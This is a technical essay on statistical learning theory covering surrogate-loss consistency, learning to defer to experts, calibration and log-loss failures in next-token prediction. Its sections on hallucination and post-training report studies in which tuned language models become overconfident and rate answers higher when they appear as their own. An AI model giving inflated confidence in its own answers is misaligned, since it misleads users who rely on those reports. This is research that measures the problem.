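The left-hand side of the bound is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. On the right, the trained classifier has the lowest loss in its class, so only the gap of 0.656 remains. The square-root formula gives √(2 × 0.656) ≈ 1.15, which is higher than any possible error rate. Solving T(t) = 0.656 exactly gives a limit of 0.988. Because the labels have no noise, every mistake has a loss of at least ln 2, which lowers the limit to 0.656/0.693 ≈ 0.947. All three limits are valid, but they don't rule out any classifier in H, because none has an error rate above 0.8.

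With an intercept, the class contains a perfect classifier and the gap disappears. The bound then guarantees that a classifier with a loss near the minimum makes almost no mistakes. H-consistency bounds limit the error rate in terms of the surrogate loss, but they don't remove the errors caused by a poor class. Mao and colleagues state that minimizing the surrogate loss over H does not, in general, minimize the error rate over H. They also prove that, under general assumptions, any bound relating the two shortfalls must include the gaps.

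The gap is also hard to measure, because the same loss curve can occur with different gaps. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the class and the distribution that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". Suppose a network's logistic loss levels off at 0.3 nats even with unlimited data. If the labels are so noisy that no function could achieve a lower loss, the gap is zero and the network classifies as well as any function could. If some function outside the class predicts the labels perfectly, the gap is 0.3 and the bound allows an error rate of up to 43%.

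Mao and colleagues note in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* that the gap terms vanish when the problem is realizable, and their paper on growth rates calls this case particularly relevant to complex neural networks. That may be right for tasks with clean labels and very large models. But realizability requires a single setting of the weights that is correct on the whole distribution, and a perfect fit to the training set shows only that the class can fit a finite sample.

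### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model mislabels it. To measure robustness, researchers count a prediction as wrong if the model mislabels any point within a small distance γ of the input. The usual surrogate is the highest value of φ(y · h(x′)) over all points x′ within that distance.

Zhong proves that this surrogate has no useful H-consistency bound when φ is convex or a sigmoid loss. The result holds whenever H contains the zero function and, for some input, one function in H labels the whole neighbourhood + and another labels it −. Any valid bound must then allow an excess robust error of at least one half, even for a function that minimises the surrogate loss exactly.

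A single input with evenly split labels shows why. For a convex φ, any score α at that input has an expected loss of at least ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), which is at least φ(0). The zero function reaches φ(0), so it minimises the surrogate. But a score of zero counts as a robust error under either label, so the zero function has a robust error rate of 1. A function that is positive throughout the neighbourhood is wrong only when the label is −, so its robust error rate is ½. The argument doesn't depend on scores of exactly zero, because a function with tiny scores that change sign within the neighbourhood has nearly the same surrogate loss as the zero function and the same robust error rate of 1.

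This argument does not depend on limited capacity, so it also applies to the class of all functions. Even an unrestricted learner cannot minimise the adversarial loss one input at a time, as it usually can with other losses, because the adversarial loss at one input depends on the function's values at neighbouring inputs. The minimizability gap can therefore be positive for the class of all functions.

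Zhong avoids the negative result by proving useful bounds for a non-convex surrogate, the ρ-margin loss, which falls linearly from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of ρ and is constant elsewhere. Bounds also hold for hinge and sigmoid surrogates if every input's label probabilities are at least a fixed distance from 50%, which excludes the coin-flip example. These bounds still contain minimizability gaps, so a class with no robust classifier remains a problem.

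### Learning to defer

Some systems can pass a case to an expert instead of answering. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and can hand an image to a radiologist. The model scores each label and a "defer" option, then takes the option with the highest score. In the simplest version, the *deferral loss* is 1 if whoever makes the final decision is wrong and 0 otherwise. As with ordinary classification, engineers train on a smooth surrogate.

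An early surrogate extends cross-entropy. Let p(y) and p(defer) be the softmax probabilities of the correct label and of deferring. The loss is

−ln p(y) − ln p(defer) when the expert is right

−ln p(y) when the expert is wrong

This loss is Bayes-consistent but not realizable H-consistent. Suppose the expert is right and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to deferring and 0.01 to the correct label. Deferring gives the right answer, but the loss is about 4.6. Splitting the probability evenly between the two options would reduce it to 1.4. The loss therefore pushes the model to learn the labels of cases that it could simply defer. A model with unlimited capacity can do this without making its other predictions worse, but a restricted one may not be able to.

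Mozannar and colleagues replace the sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum. When the expert is right, their loss is proportional to −ln(p(y) + p(defer)), which is near zero if the model either answers correctly or defers. The scaling argument from the previous section then applies again, because multiplying the scores of a perfect system by a large constant brings the loss to zero. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether the loss was also Bayes-consistent, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) prove that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*.

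Mao and colleagues point out in the same paper that the cross-entropy version has an H-consistency bound. In ordinary classification, such a bound implies realizable H-consistency for softmax losses, because the gap is zero whenever the class contains a perfect classifier. But in deferral, the gap can remain even when a perfect combination of model and expert exists.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the analysis to several experts. They consider systems that learn prediction and deferral together, and two-stage systems that keep an existing model fixed and learn only where to send each case.

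| Surrogate for the deferral loss | Bayes-consistent | Realizable H-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy version, one expert | Yes | No |
| One-vs-all version, one expert | Yes | No |
| Logarithm-of-a-sum version, one expert | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier joint losses, several experts | Yes | No |
| New joint loss, mean-absolute-error form | Yes | Yes |
| New two-stage loss, three or more experts | Yes, if at most one expert is right on each case | Yes, under the same condition |

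The positive results for realizable H-consistency assume that the class is closed under scaling. The condition in the last row is restrictive, since two competent radiologists will usually both be right. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes an earlier two-stage loss that is realizable H-consistent only when consulting an expert has a constant cost, whether or not the expert is right.

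These distinctions matter most on data built to be realizable. Mozannar and colleagues generated data with 30 input dimensions on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule, working with a simulated human, make no errors. Training with their loss brought the error close to zero, as did a slow exact search, but none of the earlier methods they tried came close. On a noisier version where the best possible error was about 7.5%, their loss reached 17.8%, the best earlier method 21.4%, and the exact search 11.2%. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier and deferral rule that do noticeably better than a coin flip, even when a perfect pair exists, so a better loss does not remove the optimisation error.

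In tests with several experts on real images, Mao and colleagues found that the choice of loss made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to how often the system deferred. With two simulated experts on a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy was 95.9% and 95.8% with two earlier losses and 96.1% with the new one. The model labelled 65% and 79% of the images itself with the earlier losses, and 27% with the new one.

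For a system meant to defer to people, that could mean handing over about twice as many cases or more for almost no gain in accuracy. When the model and the person would both be right, the basic deferral loss is zero either way, so it does not discourage unnecessary deferrals. Engineers can add a penalty for each deferral or cap the share of cases that people receive. But if the loss penalizes every deferral, only a system that never defers can have a deferral loss of zero, so realizable H-consistency no longer guarantees anything about a system that needs to defer to experts.

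The basic deferral loss also treats people only as a source of accurate answers. Its optimal rule defers when the person is more likely to be right than the model, so a sufficiently accurate model would never defer. If designers want human review for another reason, such as accountability, they have to build that reason into the loss or require review through a separate rule.

Mozannar and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained to complement a person may have a high error rate on the cases it hands over, because the loss doesn't require it to learn them. If the radiologist is away and the model has to handle every case, its accuracy could be much lower than that of the model and radiologist together. Adding an ordinary classification loss trains the model on those cases too, but the combined loss is no longer realizable H-consistent.

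## When minimising a proper loss gives calibrated probabilities

Suppose a hospital's software sends an X-ray to a radiologist whenever its own confidence falls below 90%. The rule works as intended only if the software is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and a low error rate does not ensure this. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every probability v it gives, the event happens on a fraction v of the inputs that receive v. Of the days with a 40% forecast of rain, for example, 40% should be wet. (Some papers describe Bayes-consistent losses as "classification-calibrated", which is a different idea.)

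A loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one, and *strictly proper* if every other prediction does worse. Squared loss is strictly proper. If rain has probability p, a forecast of v has an expected squared loss of

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest at v = p. Log loss is strictly proper too. Absolute error is not: when p is 0.4, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 0.

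A learner with unlimited capacity can minimise a strictly proper loss separately for each input, so it predicts the true probability everywhere. Every input with a forecast of 0.4 has a true probability of 0.4, so the predictor is calibrated.

This argument does not work for a restricted class. The straight-line rain forecaster from the first section minimises squared loss within its class, but it forecasts 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 where the frequencies are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Its class also contains the constant forecast 0.5, which is calibrated because it rains on half of all evenings. But the constant forecast has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the miscalibrated line, so minimising the loss selects the line.

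### Logistic regression on two overlapping groups

The same thing can happen with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the user guide of a popular software library described logistic regression's predictions as well calibrated by default, on the grounds that the method optimises log loss directly. The paper gives a counterexample with a single input feature x.

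Half of the examples have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Logistic regression computes a *logit*, wx + b, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−(wx + b))). By symmetry the best b is 0, and the best w is about 1.45.

| Range of x | Share of inputs | True probability of label 1 | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
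| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

Events with a forecast of 75% happen half the time, and events with a forecast of 85% always happen. The class again contains the calibrated constant 0.5 (with w and b both zero), but that constant has a log loss of 0.69, against 0.42 for the fitted model. The true probabilities would have a loss of 0.35.

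### Adjusting a predictor's outputs

We can correct this model's forecasts without looking at x again. Replacing every forecast above 0.81 with 1, every forecast below 0.19 with 0, and the rest with 0.5 gives the true probabilities.

Błasiok and colleagues call a function κ that changes forecasts in this way a *post-processing*. They prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing lowers its expected loss. To see why, group the inputs that share a forecast v, and let q be the frequency of the event in that group. A post-processing must give the whole group a single number, and q is the number with the lowest expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, q equals v in every group, so no change helps. Otherwise, changing v to q lowers the loss in each group where they differ.

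Unlike the argument for unlimited capacity, the proof considers groups of inputs rather than individual inputs, so the class doesn't need to contain every function. It only needs to contain every function obtained by relabelling the outputs of one of its members. Decision trees have this property because a tree sorts inputs into a limited number of leaves and can assign any number to each leaf. The tree with the lowest squared loss is therefore calibrated, even if it has only two leaves.

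Neural networks cannot compute every abrupt relabelling, and no real predictor is perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version that allows only gradual adjustments, κ(v) = v + η(v). The function η must be *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that its values at two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts do. With y as the label (0 or 1), f(x) as the forecast and E for the average over the data, they define

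post-processing gap = E[(y − f(x))²] − the lowest E[(y − κ(f(x)))²] over such adjustments

smooth calibration error = the highest E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))] over 1-Lipschitz η with values between −1 and 1

The smooth calibration error is large when someone could predict the forecaster's errors from the forecasts alone. The two quantities satisfy

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

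Both halves come from expanding a square. Adding η to the forecasts lowers the squared loss by 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²], which is at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the other half, write β for E[(y − f)η] and add βη to the forecasts instead. The loss then falls by at least 2β² − β² = β². (Clipping the new forecasts to lie between 0 and 1 only lowers the loss further.)

In the rain example, changing 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 is just gradual enough to count as allowed post-processing. The post-processing gap is therefore 0.02, which is the line's entire approximation error. The smooth calibration error is also 0.02, so the inequality becomes 0.0004 ≤ 0.02 ≤ 0.04.

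The value is only 0.02, even though the forecaster's probabilities are off by 0.13 on average. η can only change gradually, so opposite errors at nearby forecasts largely cancel. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that acting on a predictor's forecasts can lead to very bad decisions even when its smooth calibration error is near zero. Suppose that half of all events get a forecast of 49% and always happen, and the other half get 51% and never happen. The smooth calibration error is about 0.005, but a person who bets on every event above 50% loses every time. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts before acting on them restores a weaker guarantee, and in this example the person would be right about half the time.

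For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar two-sided inequality in which the adjustments apply to the logit. This suits neural networks, which usually convert a logit into a probability in their last step.

### Why deep networks plausibly qualify

Logistic regression can rescale all its logits or shift them by a constant, and training has already found the best scale and shift. It cannot turn a linear function into the step function that the overlapping groups require. A deep network can apply a nonlinear function to its logits, because a few layers can compute a gradual function of one number.

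Błasiok and colleagues argue from this that well-trained deep networks should be close to calibrated. If a simple adjustment would noticeably lower a network's loss, its developers could achieve the same reduction by adding a layer or two and training further. Developers of leading models have probably made such easy improvements already. Gradient descent may also find the adjustment without extra layers.

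These arguments are informal, but one version has a proof. Suppose the learner minimises squared loss plus λ times a complexity measure, such as depth. Suppose also that the class contains every gradual adjustment of its members, and that each adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. The selected predictor then has a post-processing gap of at most λ, since otherwise some adjusted version would have a lower total. Its smooth calibration error is at most √λ, or 0.01 when λ is 0.0001.

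A network with a fixed number of layers does not strictly meet the second assumption, because the adjustment may need a layer that the network lacks or already uses for something else. A rich class can also fail to meet it. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, checked kernel methods, which can approximate a very broad range of functions. The assumption holds for one common kernel with a single input feature, but fails for the same kernel with several features and for the widely used Gaussian kernel. They still prove that the calibration error of these methods shrinks with more data, but more slowly.

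Engineers can check a network's calibration directly, because the post-processing gap depends only on forecasts and outcomes, whereas the minimizability gap from the previous section depends on functions that nobody has found. They can fit an adjustment to the network's forecasts on one set of held-out data and test it on another. If the adjustment lowers the loss on the second set, the network was miscalibrated, and they can use the same adjustment to correct it.

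The theory concerns the loss on the whole distribution, so a network that overfits its training data can still be poorly calibrated. Researchers in 2017 found that the image classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated, and Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to training that fitted small datasets perfectly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue training after the loss on new data has started to rise. Language-model developers watch the loss and stop earlier.

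### Calibrated language models and false statements

A language model gives a probability to every possible text, so it too can have a loss that some simple adjustment would lower. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/(number of possible errors). Their measure of miscalibration is

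δ = | the model's total probability for A − the true probability of A |

If we multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, the log loss changes with s at a rate whose size at s = 1 is exactly δ. Unless δ is zero, moving s slightly away from 1 in one direction would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that training should make δ small for any class of models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling". This requirement is modest, so a small δ is only weak evidence of a model's quality. Even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

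They then prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts)/(number of errors) − δ

The misclassification rate measures how well the model's probabilities separate valid texts from errors. It is the share of texts that the rule "a text is valid if it is in A" misclassifies in an equal mix of training texts and random errors.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. No date exceeds the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the correct one, and has a misclassification rate of one half. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often the model names a wrong date. Its probabilities are calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for facts that appear only once in training.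 If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Birthdays missing from the training data are a problem of finite data, and a larger network would not help. The bound also covers limited capacity. If no model in the class can separate valid texts from errors, the misclassification rate stays high with any amount of data, and a calibrated model must generate errors. A learner with infinite error-free data and unlimited capacity would match the training distribution and generate no errors.

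Not every language model has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Its δ is large because its outputs do not match the distribution of its training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the work, concludes that models trained to be truthful should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such models can still express honest confidence about facts, because δ compares a model with its training text, not with the truth of its answers.

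### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

Users care more about whether an answer is right than about the probability of its exact wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a language model gives them separate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure *semantic calibration*. They sample 50 answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is correct, for example 70% of the time among questions with 70% confidence.

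Pretraining rewards predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), so it does not target this property directly. But Nakkiran and colleagues prove an equivalence like the one for ordinary predictors. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no reweighting of all the answers in its largest group, by a factor that depends only on its confidence, would lower its log loss.

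A language model writes from left to right, so it would have to begin such an adjustment at the first token. Before writing anything, it would need an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up with a "Paris" answer. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that *base models*, which have had only pretraining, will be calibrated when this estimate is easy to learn. They expect calibration for direct answers, but not when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the answer then depends on steps the model has not yet taken.

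They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, in more than 650 evaluations. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a full sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated too, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. This would be expected if limited capacity reduces a model's accuracy but not its ability to adjust its confidence. However, earlier studies found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, and entropy calibration, a different property, also depends on scale.

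Written reasoning made the models miscalibrated on the mathematics problems, as predicted. On grade-school problems, the base models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. Where the component learned to do this well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The equivalence has been proved, but the full explanation also assumes that pretraining finds every easily learned adjustment.

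### What further training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI's 2023 histograms for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are an early example of how this affects calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but afterwards they no longer did.

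More recent models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The calibration error below is the average difference between the probabilities a model gave to the options and how often those options were correct.

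| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

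After tuning, every model was more accurate and less well calibrated. The tuned models were tested in the usual chat format, but about five-sixths of the average increase in calibration error remained without it.

The objective is a better explanation for the change than limited capacity, which cannot be the cause because both models in each pair have the same architecture. A reward for correct answers favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer, and an unrestricted learner trained on that reward would do so too. The trigram model with the lowest error rate likewise always output "her".

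Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with log loss. They were better calibrated than the third version, which was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from comparisons between answers and does not use a proper loss. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that small Qwen and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning were most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. A Qwen model trained with rewards based on the Brier score, another name for squared loss, was well calibrated.

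The calibration guarantee from a proper loss also applies only to the probabilities that the loss trains. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models to write their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was between 0.17 and 0.52. Tuned models gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

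Sampling can still give a usable warning that an answer may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent, a crude way to act on semantic confidence. This led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so it would lower a model's score on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

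### Average frequencies and individual probabilities

A perfectly calibrated predictor can still be far from the true probability on a particular input, because calibration only requires each forecast to equal the average true probability over the inputs that receive it. The constant rain forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but the chance of rain after a low reading is 0.9. The first section's predictor, which output 0.01 for every input, was also calibrated, although the event was certain on 1% of inputs and impossible on the rest.

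Calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. If low readings became more common and made up 60% of evenings, it would rain on 66% of evenings and the constant forecast of 0.5 would no longer be calibrated. The Bayes-optimal forecasts of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would still be correct. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the right answers there differ from what people usually write. Arguments that an ideal predictor would be safe generally rely on it giving the true probability for each input, which calibration on average does not guarantee.

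## Next-token prediction when the model cannot represent the data

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token joins the text from which the model predicts the next. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product. For a text of three tokens,

P(abc) = P(a) · P(b after a) · P(c after ab)

In pretraining, the loss on each token is −ln of the probability the model assigns to it given the real text before it. These probabilities multiply to P(text), the model's probability for the whole text, so the losses add up to −ln P(text). Minimising the total loss over many texts is therefore maximum likelihood over whole sequences, even though the model predicts one token at a time.

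Next-token prediction is a special case of *behaviour cloning*, in which a model learns from recordings to predict what a demonstrator, such as a human driver, does next in each situation. A common worry is that the model's mistakes compound. A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb reaches positions the demonstrator never visited, where it may steer even worse. Language-model researchers call this *exposure bias*, because the model trains on real text but has to continue its own. Theorists long thought that the data needed for behaviour cloning grew with the square of the sequence length, H.

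### A guarantee that does not depend on length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that length need not matter if the true distribution lies in the model class. Their measure of error is the *Hellinger distance* between the true distribution P over whole sequences and the model's distribution Q. Its square is

D² = Σ (√P(s) − √Q(s))²

with one term for each possible sequence s. D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. If someone grades every sequence between 0 and 1, for correctness or anything else, the average grades under P and Q differ by at most D.

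Small differences at each position can add up to a large distance. The D² between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.0001 for one toss, but about 0.79 for 10,000.

For a class of N models and n training sequences, Foster and colleagues' guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n

With a billion models, a million sequences and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.00005, so the average grade is off by at most 0.7 percentage points, whether the sequences have 10 tokens or 10,000. This holds regardless of length only if N does not grow with H. N would grow if the model had a separately chosen component for each position, but most networks reuse the same weights at every position. Similar bounds hold for infinite classes.

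The proof compares each rival model Q with the true distribution P. The average of √(Q(s)/P(s)) over sequences s drawn from P is 1 − D²/2. For n independent sequences, the product of these square roots has average (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The probability that Q gives the training data a higher likelihood than P does is also at most e^(−nD²/2). Summing over all N models gives the bound. Sequence length does not appear in the bound because each sequence counts as a single observation.

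The argument holds only if the true distribution P is in the model class. Maximum likelihood selects the member with the highest likelihood, so if P is a member, the selected model's likelihood is at least as high as P's. If P is not a member, the selected model is only guaranteed to have a likelihood at least as high as the other members', and the proof gives no limit on its error.

### How log loss selects the worse model

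*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs classes in which some model has a D² of at most ε², but the model that minimises log loss has a D² of at least order min(1, ε²H). If ε = 0.01 and H = 10,000 tokens, ε²H equals 1, so the selected model's D² is of constant order even though another model in the class has a D² of at most 0.0001. More data doesn't close this gap, which arises even when training finds the exact minimum of the log loss.

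A simplified version of their construction has two prompts, a class of two models, and responses of 10,000 tokens. The correct response is all "a" tokens for the common prompt and all "b" tokens for the rare prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common prompt (99.99%) | Always correct | First token wrong 20% of the time |
| Rare prompt (0.01%) | Picks every token by a coin flip | Always correct |
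| Share of responses with an error | 0.01% | 20% |
| D² | 0.0002 | 0.21 |
| Expected log loss | 0.69 | 0.22 |

By any measure, Model A goes wrong far less often than B, but minimizing log loss selects B. On the rare prompt, A has a loss of ln 2 at each of 10,000 positions, or about 6,900 in total, which is enough to outweigh the prompt's rarity. By contrast, a prompt with a probability of 0.01% contributes at most 0.0002 to D², however badly a model handles it. With texts shorter than about 3,200 tokens, the same training would select A.

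In Gu and colleagues' experiment with synthetic biographies, a small model learned to predict common text instead of rare facts. Here, by contrast, minimizing log loss means accepting lower accuracy on the common prompt to avoid an enormous loss on the rare one. An unrestricted learner would combine A's response to the common prompt with B's response to the rare one.

The failure gets worse if A gives the correct rare tokens a lower probability. If each of those tokens has probability 1/W, A's loss on the rare prompt is H ln W. Rohatgi and colleagues get the same failure at any length by making W large enough, so without a limit on W, no fixed multiple of the best model's error bounds the log-loss minimiser's error. With a limit, they prove that the minimiser's D² is at most of order H ln W times the smallest D² in the class, for a fixed probability of success.

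One shared weight has the same effect as a class of two models, which may look contrived. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, consider a model with a single weight θ between 0 and 1 that writes sequences of zeros and ones. For one prompt in H, the correct output is all ones, and the model writes a one at each step with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). For the other prompts, the correct output is a sequence of fair coin flips, and the model writes a one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ/√H)). Setting θ = 0 is exactly right for these more common prompts and gives a D² of at most 2/H.

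The likelihood, however, is highest at θ = 1, because throughout the allowed range the rare prompt pushes θ up with a strength of at least 0.27 and the common prompts push it down with a strength of at most 0.25. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, the fitted model produces about 25 too many ones in a typical response to a common prompt. D² rises from at most 0.0002 to about 0.06.

Exposure bias does not affect this example, because each token's probability depends only on the prompt and not on earlier tokens. The error comes from the choice of θ during training, so training the model on its own outputs would not correct it.

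### Alternatives to log loss

Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether a different method could keep the error within a fixed multiple of the best in the class. If computing time is no object, the answer is yes. A method called the ρ-estimator compares models in pairs. On each training text it computes

score = (√A − √B)/(√A + √B)

where A and B stand for the probabilities that the two models give to the whole text. The score always lies between −1 and 1, so an extremely improbable text cannot dominate. In the example above, each common text favours model A by 0.056 and each rare text favours model B by almost 1. The rare texts are 10,000 times less frequent, so A wins.

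The ρ-estimator compares each model with every other and returns the one whose worst comparison is best. The returned model's D² is at most a constant times the smallest D² in the class, plus an estimation error that does not depend on H. But the estimator has to search over all pairs of models, which is impractical for neural networks. Engineers could use it to choose among a few trained models, though that would not help if training with log loss had produced the same mistake in all of them.

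Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a loss for each token can lead to a D² of order H times the best in the class. Their theorem covers any learner that fixes its choice for each position before looking at later ones, even if it knows the true distribution up to that point. The proof has two weaknesses as evidence about language models. It uses a class with a separate component for each position, unlike a transformer, and the best model's D² in the construction is only 2^(−H). For 100 tokens that is about 10^(−30), so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. Rohatgi and colleagues leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

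Some modifications still help. When engineers train a small model to copy a large one, they can look up the probability the large model gives each token. Rohatgi and colleagues mix a little of that probability into the small model's probability before taking the logarithm, which caps the loss on any token. The cap removes the dependence on W but leaves a factor of roughly H.

Rohatgi and colleagues study *autoregressive linear models*, which compute next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, much like the last layer of a language model whose earlier layers are frozen. They assume that learning parities with noise is hard, a standard assumption in cryptography. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm of any kind can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of H when there are at least H features. This rules out a constant factor but not, for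 example, √H.

Jiang and colleagues have since reduced the factor to √H for models with two possible tokens. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, it falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. Their algorithm gives less weight to the few training sequences that most affect the parameters. They also prove that no efficient algorithm that returns a member of the class can do better in general, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm that can return a model outside the class might still do better.

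### The choice of distance

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the growth with length comes from measuring error by Hellinger distance. It uses *KL divergence* instead, the average of ln(P(s)/Q(s)) over true sequences. KL divergence is the model's expected log loss minus the lowest achievable, so the model in the class with the lowest expected log loss also has the lowest divergence. The paper proves that, with finite data, the multiple of the best-in-class divergence can stay close to 1 at any length. The estimation error depends on H instead, but it shrinks with more data.

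These results are consistent with those of Rohatgi and colleagues. In the two-prompt example, the KL divergences are the log losses in the table, 0.69 for A and 0.22 for B. B is better for compressing text, because A would need 10,000 bits to encode each rare response, but A is better for producing correct responses. A small KL divergence guarantees a small error in any average grade, but neither model's divergence is small, so the guarantee doesn't help here.

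Log loss is safe when some model in the class is close to the truth in *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ P(s)²/Q(s) − 1

which becomes very large if the model gives far too little probability to something that happens. Foster and colleagues prove that the log-loss minimiser's D² is at most of the order of the smallest χ² in the class, plus an estimation error that does not grow with length. Model A fails this condition because it gives the correct rare response a probability of 2^(−10,000). Suppose A instead gave the whole correct response half of the time. Its χ² would be 0.0001 and its log loss about 0.00007, and training would select it at any length.

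All these bounds are worst cases, so they show that bad combinations of data and model class exist, not that web text and transformers form one. They also provide little information when the best model in the class is itself far from the truth. The two coins in the earlier example differ by only one percentage point per toss, yet their D² over 10,000 tosses is 0.79. A bound of three times that is more than 2, the highest possible value. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether guarantees of this form are meaningful for language-model pretraining, and how fast errors grow in real models has to be measured.

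### Imitating a more complex demonstrator

In imitation learning, the demonstrator is often more complex than the imitator. A driver may remember a cyclist who has just passed behind a lorry, while the imitator receives only the current camera image. A small language model trained on a large one's outputs may lack the capacity to reproduce them. The horizon-free guarantee covers neither case. Guarantees for Bayesian imitators, which weigh several hypotheses about the demonstrator, often assume that one of those hypotheses is true.

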